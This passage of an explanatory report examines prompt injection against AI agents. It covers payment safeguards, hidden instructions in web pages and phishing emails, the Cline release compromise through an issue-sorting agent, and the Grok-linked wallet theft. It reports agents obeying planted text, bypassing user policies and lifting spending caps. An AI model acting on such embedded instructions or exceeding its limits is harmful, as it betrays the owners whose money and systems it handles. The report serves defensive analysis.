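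Asking users less often may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, with no access to anything outside it, cut the number of requests by 84%.

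### Spending limits, delays and undoing

Other controls limit the damage if a bad action gets through. Suppose the bank refuses any payment above £2,000. A hijacked assistant could still make ten payments of £2,000 in an hour. A further limit of £5,000 a week would cap the loss at £5,000 for each week before somebody notices. If the owner checks the bank statement every Friday, the weekly limit is a reasonable estimate of the worst case. If nobody looks for three months, the loss could exceed £60,000.

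Delaying a payment gives the owner time to notice fraud before the money leaves. The bank could hold the first payment to any new account for two days and text the owner about it. The text has to come from the bank, because a hijacked assistant could leave the payment out of its summary. The hold should apply only to unusual payments, because delaying every payment would probably teach the owner to ignore the texts. Even then, a new supplier with an urgent bill would have to wait.

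Deletions are the easiest harm to make reversible. The assistant can move emails to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately, and the firm can keep old versions of the supplier list. Bank transfers are much harder to reverse. The theft of private data, such as a customer list, can't be undone, so the firm has to rely on preventing it.

### When the advantage shifts to the defender

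Sending 1,000 emails helps an attacker only if each one has some chance of working. If the payment software pays only approved suppliers, at their saved account numbers, the chance that an email alone sends money to an outsider is zero. The attacker instead has to find a mistake in the software or get a false account number saved. Exploiting a mistake in the software would work every time until somebody found the mistake, but a programmer could then remove it completely.

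This advantage depends on three conditions. Software must be able to recognise the harmful action without interpreting prose, the agent must be unable to change the rules or the records behind them, and the owner must be able to say in advance what the task involves. Payments to regular suppliers meet all three. A free-form reply to a customer fails the first, as does an agent that can run any command on a computer, like those in INFUSE. An open-ended request fails the third.

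The loss of usefulness follows the same pattern. It was small for CaMeL on AgentDojo's well-defined tasks but large when the agent had to work through a screen. The small firm could let its assistant pay regular suppliers unattended when the invoice matches an order, and leave new suppliers, changed account numbers and unusual amounts to the owner. The owner might then have two or three decisions a week, few enough to phone the supplier before approving each one.

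## What attackers have done so far

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far, mostly in controlled tests. To judge the danger to the small firm, its owner also needs to know what real attackers have done. The public evidence is of four kinds:

| Evidence | What it establishes | How much was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations | An attack can work | Attacks on more than a dozen commercial products, and thousands of successful attempts in contests |
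| Hostile text found outside tests | Somebody is trying | Thousands of web pages and several email campaigns |
| Confirmed compromises | An agent obeyed a real attacker | Very few, of which the Cline case of February 2026 is among the best documented |
| Confirmed losses | An attack cost somebody money or data | Fewer still, including one theft of $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency, most of it reportedly returned |

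Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on agents. Constantin counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) described a Cornell Tech and Yale test in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps. A cap does little to limit theft if the agent can lift it. EchoLeak and the Bunq test were also demonstrations, and neither is known to have harmed a customer. Researchers can spend months on one product and don't need to profit from it, so their successes are weak evidence of how often criminals will try.

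### Instructions on web pages

In April 2026, Google published a survey of hostile instructions on the public web. Its security teams searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each phrase fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because many research papers and blog posts about prompt injection quote examples of it.

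Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to recommend a business, add context to a summary or stay away from the site. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete its user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and it found few attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

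Google's detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no page counts, so the increase could be a few new pages or many. The search would also have missed unusual wording and most of social media. Google searched for hostile text, not for victims, and reports no case of an agent acting on the text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Not all were hostile, since some site owners only wanted to protect their content or detect AI visitors.

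The team also ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models. Smaller models reading pages as plain text obeyed the instructions most often, in up to 8% of tests. Models obeyed less often when the page kept its structure, which gave them clues about where the text came from. These tests show that some of the instructions could work, but not that they had worked on agents in actual use.

A few templates accounted for most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. The security company Forcepoint saw a similar pattern and thought it suggested organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The people behind such tooling need not be criminals, since Google found one elaborate instruction that seemed to come from commercial software for improving search rankings.

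Some web pages are designed to take money from agents. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used a site that posed as documentation for a nonexistent software library to attract AI coding assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, this site ran a payment scam, the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and the attackers had pushed both up the search results. The campaigns show that criminals now write pages for agents that can pay, but finding such a page doesn't show that an agent paid.

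### Instructions in email

Until recently, most hostile instructions in email were meant for spam filters. Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing tried to make AI security tools let a malicious email through. A specialist interviewed by IT Brew had seen a few dozen distinct emails of this kind in one week but had not seen the technique work. These attacks don't misuse an agent's authority, because an email that fools a filter still has to deceive a person.

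By October, some phishing emails also contained instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a stolen login. Hidden instructions could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, which might lead a user who had overlooked the email to open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or report that any assistant had followed the hidden instructions.

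Sublime observed an invoice fraud with a similar design on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to financial controllers that appeared to come from their company's chief executive or co-founder. Each contained an invoice for about $88,000, a faked earlier conversation and a discount that would soon expire. Invisible text instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an address in the target's accounts department.

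A rule that lets an agent write only to colleagues would not have stopped this, because the message would have stayed inside the company. It would also have reached the accounts staff from a colleague's mailbox. When Sublime tested several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recommended reporting the email. Trent reports no case of a victim's agent forwarding the email. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes such attacks as fairly new and changing rapidly.

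Criminals can also buy software to produce such messages. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools sold in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Virus scanners found nothing wrong with a sample PDF because it contained no malicious code. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and doubted that an agent would process one of the hidden texts as intended. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, November 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these techniques widely, and neither publication identifies an agent that followed the hidden instructions.

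Barracuda, Sublime and Proofpoint all sell protection against malicious email, so they have a commercial reason to publicise victims. None of them names one, which is mild evidence that these campaigns had little success. The evidence is only mild because a company that inspects incoming mail usually can't see what an assistant does with a message after delivery.

### The Cline release

In February 2026, a real attacker used a hijacked agent to get into the release system of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, gives a timeline in *Clinejection* (2026):

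1. *21 December 2025.* Cline's maintainers added an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the problem reports that users file on the website GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went directly into the agent's context. The agent could also run commands.
2. *1 January 2026.* Khan reported the weakness privately. He sent several more messages over the next five weeks and got no substantive reply.
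3. *31 January to 3 February.* Cline's automated publishing jobs failed in a way that suggested somebody had tampered with them.
4. *9 February.* Khan published his findings. Cline removed the agent the same day and set out to replace its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one.
5. *10 February.* An anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old ones.
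6. *17 February.* Somebody used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and then revoked the right credential.

The unauthorised version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, the personal agent that appears in several of the tests above. OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start it, so a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) judged the overall impact low. An attacker with the same credential could have published an update that stole passwords from every computer that installed it.

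Khan suspected that the intruder had entered through the problem-sorting agent but couldn't confirm it at first. According to Plushcap's summary of the maintainers' own review, the maintainers traced the weakness to prompt injection in the agent's workflow. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test attack before he published it and used it to hijack the agent. Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was or what they wanted.

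The agent had no permission to publish, but it could run commands that could alter stored files the publishing job later reused. That job held the credentials, so a list of the agent's permissions would not have shown the most dangerous path. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed to sort reports.

Opus 4.5 had resisted attacks better than any other model in Gray Swan's competition, but in Khan's copy of Cline's system it followed the planted instruction in every test, though he doesn't say how many he ran. The instruction looked like a routine set-up step. A low average failure rate did not protect Cline once somebody had found a text that worked on its agent.

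### A theft from an agent's wallet

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply. The translation was a payment command addressed to Bankrbot, an automated trading program that watches for commands on X. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order and sent the money. The attacker had deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate could not check its exact wording.

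OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the transferred tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that most of the money was returned, which would make the final loss much smaller than the headlines suggested. Bankrbot was a confused deputy because it had authority over the wallet and took Grok's words as proof that the owner wanted a payment, although a stranger had chosen those words. A fixed list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer.

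### An attack has to pay on average

If an attacker needs only one success and can send thousands of emails, known losses should arguably be much larger. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) addressed the same puzzle for ordinary internet crime. Most people had weak security, yet most went unharmed each year. They argued that a criminal who attacks a whole population needs the total income to cover the cost of attacking everyone, and so can't plan around a single vulnerable target.

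Their example is a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. An attacker who learned the name might get into that customer's account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts it opened were worth.

For a profit-seeking attacker, the condition is

*g* × *n* > *C*,

where *g* is the expected gain per target, *n* is the number of targets reached and *C* is the total cost. The cost includes writing and testing the text, sending it, and finding bank accounts to receive the money.

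Suppose a fraudster spends £5,000 to send 100,000 firms an email that tries to redirect a £1,200 payment. It can work only at firms whose agent pays invoices from incoming mail. The fraudster keeps £600 of each stolen payment on average, because banks stop or recover the rest. The table gives the total income for two attack success rates per attempt:

| Firms with such an agent | Income at a 0.5% success rate | Income at a 0.05% success rate |
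|---|---|---|
| 1% | £3,000 | £300 |
| 5% | £15,000 | £1,500 |
| 20% | £60,000 | £6,000 |

At the higher success rate, the fraud breaks even once about 1.7% of firms have such an agent, compared with about 17% at the lower rate. These invented figures show how an attack can succeed regularly and still lose money, and how a more resistant model can keep it unprofitable for longer.

Fraudsters can also deceive people instead of agents. Nearly every firm has someone who reads email, and Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while targeting people remains highly effective. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated executives and requested payments of nearly $50,000. If one email in 100,000 had worked, the senders would have collected almost $500,000.

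A fraudster can profit from adding hidden instructions to an email that already targets people, even when an attack on agents alone would lose money. Suppose the visible fraud in the example earns £6,000 from human readers, and hidden text earns another £3,000 from agents and costs almost nothing to add. The main drawback is that the hidden text may help filters recognise the email, as invisible characters helped Sublime. In this example, the fraudster would be worse off only if the hidden text caused more than a third of the emails to be blocked. This may be why the Barracuda and Sublime emails targeted both people and agents.

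Attackers can also look for richer targets. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims whose wealth is visible and well above average. The financial controllers in Sublime's campaign fit this description. If a fraudster spent $50 researching each one, one $88,000 payment would cover the research on 1,760 targets.

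Florêncio and Herley's argument applies less well to prompt injection than to guessing passwords based on dogs' names, because one hostile web page can reach many agents at no extra cost. Attackers are probably limited mainly by how few agents can make payments and how unreliable it is to hijack them. Google gives a similar explanation for the past, saying that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

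Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, also limits the argument to financially motivated crime and accepts that high-security settings should still guard against every attack. The argument doesn't cover a spy who can afford to lose money to get one company's plans, or a vandal who wants to delete strangers' files and doesn't need to make money from it. The person who installed OpenClaw on other people's computers had no obvious way to profit from it.

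### How much stays hidden

Known losses could also be small because victims don't notice or report them. If a hostile email made the small firm's assistant pay the wrong account, the owner would probably report an ordinary invoice fraud or blame a mistake by the model. Many agents keep no record of which text led to which action. A company that finds the cause may keep it quiet, and a bank whose terms treat an agent's payments as authorised may not record a theft.

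The two best-documented cases both left public traces. Cline's automated jobs ran in public, so Khan could inspect them, and Bankrbot received its instruction on a social network and paid on a public blockchain. An email agent inside a company leaves no such public traces. An organisation can also be honestly mistaken about whether it is safe. Cline's first audit found no unauthorised releases and reported that the credentials were safe, but the attacker used one of them a week later.

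But what attackers were doing in 2026 makes large hidden profits unlikely. Criminals copy methods that make money, as Trent notes of earlier tricks with QR codes and calendar invitations. If hijacking agents had been very profitable, the tools on sale in July would probably have been more than experiments, and Google would probably have found better attacks on the web. Some thefts have almost certainly gone unreported, but the evidence fits a small criminal trade better than a large one that nobody has noticed.

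The number of targets is growing. Almost a quarter of a million organisations use agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft figures in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*. That count covers agents of every kind, many of which can't make payments. Banks that block outside agents further reduce the share that can. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using their own agents to cut costs.

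In the invented example, if the share of firms that let agents pay their bills rose from 1% to 5%, the same attack would go from losing £2,000 to making a £10,000 profit. A low number of past thefts is therefore a poor guide to what will happen once many firms do this.
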